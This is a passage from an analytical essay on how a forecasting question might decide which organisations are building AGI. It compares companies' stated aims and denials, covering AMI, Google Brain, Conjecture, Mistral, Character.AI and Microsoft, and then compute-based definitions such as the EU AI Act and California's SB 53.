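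LeCun's own explanations are more ambitious. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and Brown University (2026) report that he considers large language models a dead end, and 蕃新聞 adds that he sees world models as the real route to human intelligence. The *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* paper would fully specify the level of ability missing from AMI's stated aims if he had signed it as AMI's chairman, but he signed it as a professor at New York University.

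It still seems right to count AMI. LeCun co-founded the company to pursue this agenda, so there is now little doubt about whether he speaks for his employer. The company's name also supports counting it, because LeCun introduced "Advanced Machine Intelligence" at Meta as a term to use instead of "AGI". A resolver who accepts only statements from the company itself could still leave AMI out.

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* already counts AMI among six well-funded new "AGI" companies (quotation marks in the original). Its median forecast for AMI's first frontier model is June 2039, the latest of the six. FutureSearch concedes that its measures suit labs that build language models and that AMI is taking a different route. The late date is therefore poor evidence about what AMI is trying to do.

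### Google Brain and Pathways

Google announced Pathways in 2021. That September, "Pathways: Google's AGI" (Hoang, 2021) relayed Dean's announcement at a TED conference that Google was developing a "general purpose intelligence system". The Atlas Fellow market's creator considered the same project and decided that Google Brain probably didn't count.

Google's *Introducing Pathways*, the blog post that the market's comments refer to, proposes three changes to how AI systems worked at the time. First, Google wanted to "train a single model to do thousands or millions of things", when most models did only one. The model would reuse what it had learned, so learning to read elevation from aerial photographs might help it predict where flood water would flow. Second, Pathways could combine text, images and speech, when most models took in only one of these, and it could perhaps handle more abstract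 data, such as climate measurements. Third, Pathways would activate only the parts of its network relevant to a task, when most models activated the whole network for every task, however simple. This approach had already allowed two very large Google models to use less than a tenth of the energy of comparable ones.

In the post, Google writes at length about the range of tasks its systems should handle but says almost nothing about how well they should perform them. It never mentions AGI or human-level ability. It uses people and brains as illustrations, for instance to show how odd it would be to forget everything you knew each time you learned to jump rope. Google closes by promising "more general-purpose intelligent systems", meaning more general-purpose than the specialised models of 2021.

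In the comments on Manifold's *Will an Atlas Fellow launch an AGI startup*, the argument for excluding Google Brain has several premises, some stronger than others.

The respondent assumes that Google Brain intended to develop general-purpose AI. That is roughly right, although the post credits "teams across Google Research" and doesn't name Google Brain. Attributing the plan to Google Brain therefore takes a small inference. LeCun's paper requires a similar one for Meta AI, but here the head of the whole research organisation publicly promoted the plan.

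The next premise is that an intention to develop general-purpose AI doesn't imply an intention to build AGI. This is logically correct, since someone can want a single model for a million tasks and be satisfied if it does most of them passably. But it shows only that Pathways may or may not be aimed at AGI, and the respondent treats that uncertainty as a no. That follows if the test requires proof of an AGI aim. If the test is which reading is likeliest, the resolver still has to weigh the evidence. Dean's phrase "general purpose intelligence system" suggests an AGI aim, and Hoang evidently thought it was enough. The lack of any mention of human-level ability is evidence against one, and on balance it probably justifies the exclusion, though only narrowly. The respondent more or less agrees, writing in the same comment that Pathways "comes close to aiming for AGI".

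The respondent also concedes that Google Brain's research "does substantively work towards AGI". Whether one agrees depends on how one expects AGI to come about. Someone who expects it to grow out of large models trained on many tasks will find the claim obvious, but LeCun would dispute at least part of it, because he thinks that scaling up such models is insufficient. Even if the concession is true, it doesn't show that Google Brain intended to build AGI. It is relevant to the actual-work test, where it might have been decisive.

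The exclusion is justified if the market is about intentions and its author wants fairly strong evidence of them. The comparison with Meta AI is also sound, because Meta AI's post named human-level AI as the goal and Google's didn't, even though Google Brain was arguably doing more at the time to achieve it.

In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, which inherited DeepMind's stated aim of building AGI. Google Brain's researchers now worked for an AGI builder, although nobody had published a new research plan for Pathways. The merger would barely have changed the answer to a question about the number of AGI builders, because DeepMind already counted and Google Brain no longer existed separately. But the answer to a question about how many people work for AGI builders would have jumped overnight, even though most of the newly counted people presumably kept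 doing the same work.

In August 2026, Dean founded his own company, Discovery Loop, to automate scientific research. FutureSearch lists it among its six "AGI" companies but expects it to run mainly on models that other labs build, and FutureSearch's author asks, "Is this even an AGI company?" Automating research is a very ambitious aim, but a company could pursue it by organising other people's AI without building a general system itself. Without a plan for such a system, Discovery Loop is harder to count as building AGI than AMI is.

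### A Chinese term with two translations

The usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", 通用人工智能, can also reasonably be translated as "general-purpose AI". It combines 通用, "general" or "for general use", with 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". Writers who mean AGI often add the English abbreviation. 蕃新聞, for example, puts "AGI" in brackets after 通用人工智慧, the Taiwanese form of the term, and a DoNews headline about LeCun's predictions uses both the Chinese term and the abbreviation. Without the abbreviation, readers have to rely on context.

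The best-known case is a statement from the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party. The official readout of its 28 April 2023 meeting called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, for an environment that encourages innovation, and for guarding against risks. The Chinese term can be translated as "AGI" or as "general-purpose AI". Under the first translation, China's leaders appear to endorse the goal of human-level AI, but under the second they appear to support an industry that was racing to produce its own versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months before.

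The more modest reading seems more likely, because the meeting was mainly about the economy and the readout did not describe a system or a level of ability. Even in the stronger translation, paying attention to a technology's development does not amount to planning to build it. A forecaster who treated the readout as proof of a Chinese state AGI project would be relying on a translator's choice of words and reading an intention to build into "paying attention".

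Chinese companies tend to be easier to classify. Zhipu AI was developing technology similar to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, "as a pathway to achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI)", according to a South China Morning Post report that Aguirre quotes. AGI is the end goal in that description, and the term could not sensibly refer to a general-purpose video tool. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's goal was to "explore the essence of AGI". The term is clear, but exploring the essence of AGI could mean studying it rather than building it, so DeepSeek's classification also depends on what its models are for.

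Alibaba has stated its aim more clearly over time. It earlier hoped that better models would bring it "closer to achieving AGI", which was compatible with stopping well short of AGI. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in all areas. Wu used the abbreviations AGI and ASI, so a resolver does not have to translate the terms. Searching Chinese company documents for 通用人工智能 alone would be much less reliable, because the results would include firms that only want a chatbot to handle more kinds of customer enquiry.

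## Organisations that say they are not building AGI

Some organisations say they are not building AGI, so a resolver doesn't have to interpret their plans. Their reasons differ. A nonprofit may only study models that others have trained. A company may train very large models while its chief executive dismisses AGI as a fantasy, or it may have once aimed to build AGI and dropped that aim. Microsoft is more unusual because it seems to have agreed by contract not to pursue AGI on its own.

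### Safety researchers without frontier models

The Atlas Fellow market on Manifold left out Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably because both work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and neither trains frontier models, the most capable of their time.

In one of Redwood's best-known early papers, for example, researchers studied a small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released more than three years earlier. They gave it unfinished sentences like "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", which the model usually continues with "Ann", and worked out which parts of the network find the two names and which parts rule out the repeated one. This helped them understand an old model better without building a new one. ARC has worked largely on theory, and it also tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it.

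The case for excluding Redwood and ARC depends on what they do. Being called a safety group isn't enough to exclude an organisation, since Anthropic calls itself a safety company and trains some of the most powerful models in the world.

Safety research can still help other people build AGI. Before founding ARC, Paul Christiano helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which AI companies later used to turn raw language models into usable chatbots. A resolver who judges organisations by their intentions can ignore such effects, but one who judges them by their contributions to AGI would have to consider them, and would have trouble deciding which are too indirect to count.

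### Conjecture

Conjecture, the London startup on the same list of exclusions, is harder to classify because it planned to train models and sell products. In its founding statement of April 2022, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the company wrote, "We don't intend to push the capabilities frontier", and said it didn't think it would need to do so to make a profit. But it also planned to "train and study state-of-the-art models" using modern machine-learning methods, which it expected to produce the first AGI.

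A commenter asked whether Conjecture had a reliable way to signal to companies pursuing AGI that it wasn't competing with them. Conjecture had also decided to keep its research and models private by default. Connor Leahy, its chief executive, said serious alignment work was almost certain to produce ideas that make AI more capable, and the company wanted to control who learned of them. This precaution is sensible if Conjecture means what it says about the frontier, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company is keeping its promise.

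In February 2023 Conjecture announced a new research direction called cognitive emulation. Its goal, as Longterm Wiki reproduces it, was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". The systems would reason in humanlike steps, so people could follow the reasoning and know its limits in advance.

That is the company's most explicit denial, but it does not fully rule out building AGI. "Boundable" describes how well people can predict and control a system, so a boundable system could still do nearly everything people can do. Cognitive emulation that worked across most intellectual tasks would meet many definitions of AGI. Conjecture saw cognitive emulation as a step towards solving alignment in full, and the announcement does not specify how capable the systems should become along the way.

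Critics in the AI safety community argued in 2023 that commercial pressure might lead Conjecture to join the AGI race anyway. It had raised about $10 million, mostly from investors they believed had little interest in alignment. They argued that if one of its products succeeded, competitors could copy it using stronger models, and Conjecture would then have to train state-of-the-art models itself or pay a rival for access to them. The critics also held Leahy partly responsible for accelerating the race earlier, because he had co-founded the open-source research group EleutherAI. Stability AI, which presented itself as an AGI lab, recruited much of its first team from that group. Even so, they thought Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

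Conjecture replied that its critics were blaming the wrong company. In its view, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and anyone who cared about slowing the race should campaign for a ban. This doesn't answer the prediction about what Conjecture might later do under commercial pressure, though it does make a later change of course more embarrassing.

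Conjecture's product at the time supports its claim that it was not building AGI. Verbalize, released in early 2023, turned speech into text, and the same critics thought it was no more powerful than free alternatives. The market's author was probably right to leave Conjecture out, at least on the evidence from those years.

### Mistral and Cohere

Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a Paris company that trains large language models and adapts them for businesses. He told the New York Times that the rhetoric about AGI was "about creating God" and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." Fortune (2024) reported the remarks in April 2024.

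Read literally, this is an opinion about whether AGI is possible, and Mensch could hold it while building the most capable models he can. He has since become more ambitious. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral has no plans to slow down and that Mensch was raising money to train "bigger and more powerful models". Nine days later he predicted that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months, according to *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026).

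Mensch's argument for doing this is economic. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes an essay in which he called it "a fundamental mistake" for Europe to leave frontier models to the United States and China. Europe already pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and he expects whoever owns a closed model to set its price and permitted uses. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. None of this requires a belief in AGI, and Mensch doesn't take back what he said in 2024.

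Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, doesn't believe in AGI, but the companies he wants to catch up with include OpenAI, which is openly building it. Jensen Huang thinks GPT-6 Astra already qualifies as AGI. If Huang is right, Mistral will have built AGI once it matches that model. Mensch might reply that this only shows how little the term means. A resolver using the self-description test would still have to exclude Mistral, while one using the stated-aim test would have to decide whether planning to match AGI builders counts as planning to build AGI.

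Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has also presented itself as making practical tools instead of pursuing AGI. This describes its priorities, but reveals less about what the company thinks its models could eventually do than Mensch's remark does.

### Character.AI's retreat

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, once said it aimed to build AGI but later renounced that aim. In a September 2023 interview, its co-founder and then chief executive, Noam Shazeer, said, "Our goal is to be an AGI company and a product-first company", and called AI friends "a cool first use case for AGI" (Shazeer and Wang, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, 2023).

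Shazeer had a technical reason for combining the two goals. He argued that developers who build for one narrow purpose are tempted to write special rules that don't generalise. People want to talk to a friend about anything, so a company that sells AI friends has to make its model smarter in general. The model Character.AI was then using had taken about $2 million of computing to train, and he planned a bigger one.

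Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Karandeep Anand, who later became Character.AI's chief executive, told Wired in 2025 that the company "gave up" on the founders' aspirations. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* quotes him as saying "We are no longer doing that" about the old mission of bringing "personalized superintelligence" to everyone. Character.AI had turned to open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama, and Anand wanted it to focus on entertainment.

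This denial is credible because Anand was speaking for the company about its own plans, and the company had moved away from the expensive work that pursuing AGI would require. A rule that counted Character.AI as building AGI in 2023 should have stopped counting it by 2025, as with Adept after its founders left for Amazon.

Investors valued the company at a billion dollars in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that in December a buyer won the platform, including its AI models, with a bid of just over $32 million, and that Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets.

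### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019. Until October 2025, their contract limited Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI by itself, but accounts differ on how much. According to The Decoder, independent AGI work was "off the table until 2030". TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower limit, under which Microsoft couldn't use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. If the narrower account is correct, Microsoft was free to start an AGI project with its own methods, and the contract is a poor reason for excluding Microsoft.

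The limit also depended on what the contract meant by AGI. According to programmer Simon Willison's history of the AGI clause, The Information reported that the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If the same definition governed the limit on Microsoft, the company could arguably have trained a model that matched people at most tasks without breaking the contract, as long as the model couldn't generate that much profit.

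Outsiders counted Microsoft as an AGI builder anyway. A 2020 survey of AGI projects included it, as did Schuett and colleagues in 2023. In June 2024 Glover, in *14 Artificial General Intelligence Companies to Know*, put it among five headline names. The full list also includes a maker of weapons scanners for stadiums, so a place on it is weak evidence that a company is building AGI.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) published new terms under which Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now" is consistent with the reports of an earlier restriction. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, thresholds for computing power would still apply, but the companies set these well above what the leading models of the time needed.

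Being allowed to pursue AGI did not show that Microsoft planned to, but it soon set out a plan. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the company must "train frontier models of all scales" with its own computing power and data. In November 2025, the same month, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under him. A rule that treats "superintelligence" as equivalent to AGI would count Microsoft from then.

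Whether Microsoft counted as building AGI before its contract with OpenAI changed depends on whether funding an AGI project counts as building AGI. After the October 2025 deal, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. A question about who funds AGI should include Microsoft for all dates, but one about who builds it could reasonably leave Microsoft out until the contract changed.

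### How much a denial is worth

Companies have several reasons to deny that they aim to build AGI when they do. A company that expects lawmakers to single out AGI builders may want to avoid being classed as one, particularly if campaigns for a ban like the one Conjecture favours gain support. European law currently gives companies less reason to deny the aim, because the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on the model, not on what its developer hopes to build next.

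Reputation probably matters more at the moment. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed the company's safety standards, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for some competitors' "negligence". A company that sells to cautious businesses has an interest in distancing itself from these controversies, whatever systems it is training.

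The term "AGI" may also go out of fashion. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan complained to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that the industry had moved from "AI" to "AGI" and then to "superintelligence". A company that now uses "superintelligence" for its goal can truthfully say that it isn't building AGI, because it is aiming for something beyond it.

A worked example shows how much these motives weaken a denial as evidence. Suppose a resolver has read a company's plans and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is aiming for AGI. Suppose also that 90% of companies without that aim would deny having it, as would 30% of companies with it. After a denial, the chance that the company is aiming for AGI falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. If bad publicity leads 60% of companies with the aim to deny it, the chance falls only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%. But if a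 denial would hurt a company so much that only 5% of those with the aim would make one, the chance falls to about 5%.

A denial is stronger evidence when it could harm the company making it. Researchers who want to work on AGI may leave a company that renounces it, and investors who funded that ambition may feel cheated. Futurism argues that Character.AI's retreat from training its own models undercut the promise that had made it valuable to its backers, namely that users' conversations would keep improving its model. But the company's fall in value doesn't cleanly measure the harm from that retreat, because it also faced lawsuits over harm to children and had always struggled to make money. Mistral's chief executive said he didn't believe in AGI, but investors valued the company at €21 billion in September 2026. They seem content as long as the models keep getting bigger, so the denial carries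 little risk for Mistral and is weak evidence that it isn't building AGI.

A denial may be true. Redwood, for example, has no frontier model, and a company that runs its service on other developers' models is unlikely to be building AGI in secret.

In doubtful cases, it helps to replace "AGI" in the denial with a description, such as "AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do", and ask whether the organisation would still deny building it. Anand presumably would, but LeCun wouldn't, because he objects mainly to the word. Mensch might call such a system impossible but promise the closest thing to it that Mistral can train. If the organisation would still deny it and its work is consistent with the denial, a resolver applying the stated-aim test can treat the matter as settled. Otherwise, the denial is one piece of evidence to weigh against the organisation's plans.

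The self-description test leaves less room for this, since a company that says it isn't building AGI can hardly identify as building it. If an Atlas Fellow founded a company like Mistral, raised billions to catch up with OpenAI, and repeated Mensch's line about atheism, the market's author would still have no good reason to resolve the market YES.

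## Counting by actual work: models, computing power and research

Under the actual-work test, only an organisation's models, computing power and research matter, so it makes no difference if the organisation denies building AGI. Mistral could count because of the models it trains, even though its chief executive doesn't believe in AGI.

### Building AGI without intending to

People who favour this test argue that a team could create AGI without trying to, or even without thinking AGI is possible. They assume that a system that models the world well enough will also be able to plan and solve arbitrary problems, since both depend on predicting the results of actions. They also assume that many companies profit from better models of the world whether or not they care about AGI. For example, a social network wants to predict which post will keep someone reading, and a trading firm wants to predict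 prices. If both assumptions hold, a company that never made AGI a goal could create it, and a list based on stated goals would leave that company out.

A rough calculation shows how much a social network could spend on such a model. In 2019 Facebook earned $69.7 billion from advertising, or about $191 million a day. Producing one word fragment with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost perhaps $0.00006. If choosing an item cost the same, and two billion people each saw 500 items a day, the bill would be 2 billion × 500 × $0.00006, or $60 million a day. Facebook could have paid that, but it would have taken nearly a third of its advertising revenue. A model ten times as expensive to run would have cost about three times that revenue.

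The assumption about modelling and planning is weaker. It may be true of a perfect model of the world, but a company stops paying for improvements long before its model is perfect. A system that ranks posts can predict clicks very well from the habits of similar users without being able to plan a journey. Language models are better evidence for the assumption, because they learned to translate and write code while being trained to predict text. But OpenAI, which did as much as anyone to develop this approach, was aiming for AGI all along. The argument therefore seems more convincing for companies that train big general models for commercial reasons than for trading firms.

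The obvious objection is that the test counts any sufficiently large developer, even one with no interest in AGI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that the Saudi oil company Aramco trained its Metabrain model with about half the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4. Neither Aguirre nor Schuett and colleagues list Aramco as an AGI lab, and few people would say it is trying to build AGI.

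Including Aramco is a mistake if the question is who is trying to build AGI. Aramco's intentions matter much less for a question about which organisations might produce a dangerous model, and a resolver might want a test that ignores them.

### Leading labs and a rising record

A long list of AI forecasting questions, drawn up in 2023 with recommendations for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "leading labs". A lab is leading if, within the last two years, it has made a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time of that run. This means the run used at least a hundredth as much computing as the record. Computing is measured in FLOP, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. If the record is 10^27 FLOP, a run must use at least 10^25 FLOP to qualify.

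This definition would have reversed the Atlas Fellow market's decision on Google Brain. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens (word fragments), and Google Brain's researchers did much of the work. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so PaLM took 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This was the largest known training run at the time, and Google Brain would have qualified even with a run a hundredth of the size.

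A lab can also stop qualifying without changing what it does. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the record grows at that rate from 10^27 FLOP, a lab that trains one model of 10^26 FLOP every January will fall from a tenth of the record to a fiftieth in one year.

| January of | Record | Minimum to qualify | Does the lab's new model qualify? |
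|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Yes |
| Year 1 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Year 2 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^26 | No |
| Year 3 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 1.25 × 10^27 | No |

The lab still counts in year 2 because of the model it trained in year 1. Early in year 3, that model becomes more than two years old and the lab stops counting, even though it is doing the same work as when it qualified.

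Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a lab with a constant budget could make its runs about 1.5 times larger each year. Its new models would still stop qualifying, but after about 23 months instead of 17.

Dropping such a lab is reasonable if "leading" means being near the front. It makes less sense for counting AGI builders, because the lab hasn't given up on anything and may well be closer to AGI than before.

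The record is also hard to establish. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which puts the minimum at 5 × 10^24. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and if the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would now be nearly ten times higher. An informal estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about 1.3 × 10^27, falls between Grok 4's figure and that projection. A resolver in December 2026 could defend a minimum anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25, and a mid-sized developer could easily have a model in that range.

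Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a different moving standard: a frontier model is one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. This removes the arbitrary factor of a hundred, but a single prolific lab could fill several of the ten places and push a smaller lab out.

### Fixed thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen fixed amounts of computing. The European Union's AI Act sets out two categories of models, not companies, and the broader one is the general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's guidelines add an indicative figure to the legal definition. According to SAIG, a website on AI governance, a model presumably belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, audio, images or video. By the six-operations rule, PaLM's training compute was already 25 times that figure in 2022.

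The narrower category is the general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". Under the text in force since July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

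California's SB 53, a law on transparency about the most advanced models, defines developers directly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text, which builds up the definition in stages:

- A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".
- A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.
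- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power for it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The European and Californian definitions don't mention AGI or an aim to build it. California's includes the word "intends", but only in reference to the amount of computing. A company that starts a training run and plans to take it past 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, even if it only wants a better customer-service bot, while a company that plans to build AGI with 10^24 operations doesn't qualify.

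The revenue condition separates rich companies from poor ones, which is useful to a regulator but has little to do with AGI. A startup could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it on a record training run and still not be a large frontier developer, because investment isn't revenue. But because the law adds affiliates' revenues together, a resolver doesn't have to decide whether the AGI builder is xAI or its owner, SpaceX.

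The problem with a fixed threshold is that, unlike a moving one, it covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. No model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration first used that figure in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projections of about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

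Lawmakers have partly allowed for this. The European Commission can amend its threshold as algorithms and chips improve. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions California has to make in implementing the law. New York and Illinois have followed California's wording, so a change in California could spread. A forecasting question that borrows the term "frontier developer" should specify which version of the law applies, because the definition may change before the deadline.

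### Twelve developers, and six in a table

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries around mid-2025. They came from twelve organisations: OpenAI with eight, Google with six, Anthropic with five, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu AI and Inflection with two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and Aramco with one each.

Six of the twelve are also among the eight companies that Aguirre lists as having stated an intention to develop AGI. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had no model that Epoch AI was confident had reached 10^25. Microsoft, which Schuett and colleagues counted as an AGI lab, had no such model either.

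Inflection announced its last model on the list in March 2024. Less than two weeks later, its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman left for Microsoft with much of the staff. Under the two-year rule, Inflection would still have counted as a leading lab until March 2026.

The table applies the moving threshold and the two legal thresholds to six organisations. For each organisation, it uses the largest training run for which Epoch AI has published a figure. It dates each run by the model's release or announcement, because companies rarely say when they trained a model.

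| Organisation | Run and estimate in FLOP | Leading lab in December 2026, on this run | Above the EU's 10^25 | Above California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | No, over two years old | Probably | No |
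| Aramco | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 | No, over two years old | Uncertain | No |
| Sapient Intelligence | Prototype with 27 million parameters, no estimate | No | No | No |

The OpenAI row is out of date. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computing power than GPT-4.5 did. Anthropic and Mistral have also trained newer models. The table shows only what a resolver could establish from these published estimates, so it probably leaves out a good deal.

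Sapient's founders hope to be the first to achieve AGI, but the company is far below every threshold. By the six-operations rule, a model with 27 million parameters would have to be trained on about 6 × 10^16 tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly 80,000 times as many as PaLM. Aramco comes far closer. People who think the word "trying" matters will see this as a reason to reject the test, while those who expect AGI to come only from enormous training runs will think the ranking is about right.

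Several of the estimates are too rough for a yes or no answer. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4, and California's threshold is in the middle of that range. When a developer publishes too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, so a resolver who relied on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

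Legal duties can provide better evidence. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a document on its website explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A resolver could look for those documents without estimating anything. But some companies published similar documents voluntarily before the law existed, so the resolver should check that the company says it is complying with SB 53.

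### Hidden runs, cheap methods and borrowed models

Outsiders can only estimate the size of training runs they know about, and a big lab could easily do one in private. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each has a theoretical peak of 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or about 3.4 × 10^21 for all of them. At 30% of that peak, OpenAI could reach 10^26 operations in about 27 hours. It would not stop all its other work to do this, but a tenth of the chips would be enough in a little over 11 days. At higher numerical precision the run might take twice as long, which is still short enough to go unnoticed.

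European and Californian law treat unreleased models differently. The EU AI Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A lab could therefore train the most powerful model in the world, keep it for its own researchers, and have no general-purpose AI model under the Act. California's definition applies whether or not the developer releases the model. California's approach is better for a question about AGI builders, since a lab close to AGI might have good reasons to keep its best model private.

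A computing threshold also favours one theory of how AGI will arrive. If LeCun is right that scaling up language models won't be enough, the organisation that succeeds may not be the one with the largest run. Even among language models, computing power only loosely predicts ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models at the time fell below California's threshold, and that better algorithms could allow more capable and riskier models to fall below it too.

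The size of the final training run can fall while a lab is doing more research. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A resolver could use that spending as the standard instead. It would be closer to what people mean by working on AGI, but companies seldom publish it in comparable form. For a large company like Meta, the resolver would also have to separate AI research from the systems that choose which adverts to show. Epoch AI tries to do so and admits that the line "is not necessarily a clean one". The argument about unintended AGI treats a feed-ranking model as a possible source of AGI, and the advertising systems are closely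 related to that model, so excluding them means partly abandoning the argument.

Companies can also build on other developers' models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered models made this way, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado. Or suppose a startup fine-tunes an open model that required 2 × 10^26 operations, adding 10^23 of its own. California's definition requires that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing, so the startup apparently isn't a frontier developer, however capable its model is. Jeff Dean's company, Discovery Loop, would probably fall below every threshold here if it automated scientific research using other labs' models, as FutureSearch expects.

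Rented chips need their own rule. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a standard based on owning chips would count the cloud companies and leave out two of the best-known AI labs. Counting whoever uses the chips would include both labs, but a resolver would then have many other users to consider. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

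## The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects

A count based on computing power leaves out projects that can't afford much of it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, looked for every active AGI project worldwide, from Google's DeepMind to programmers working alone, and applied the same written rules to all of them. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. The researchers wanted the number partly because, in a mathematical model of a race to AGI, more competitors made the race more dangerous.

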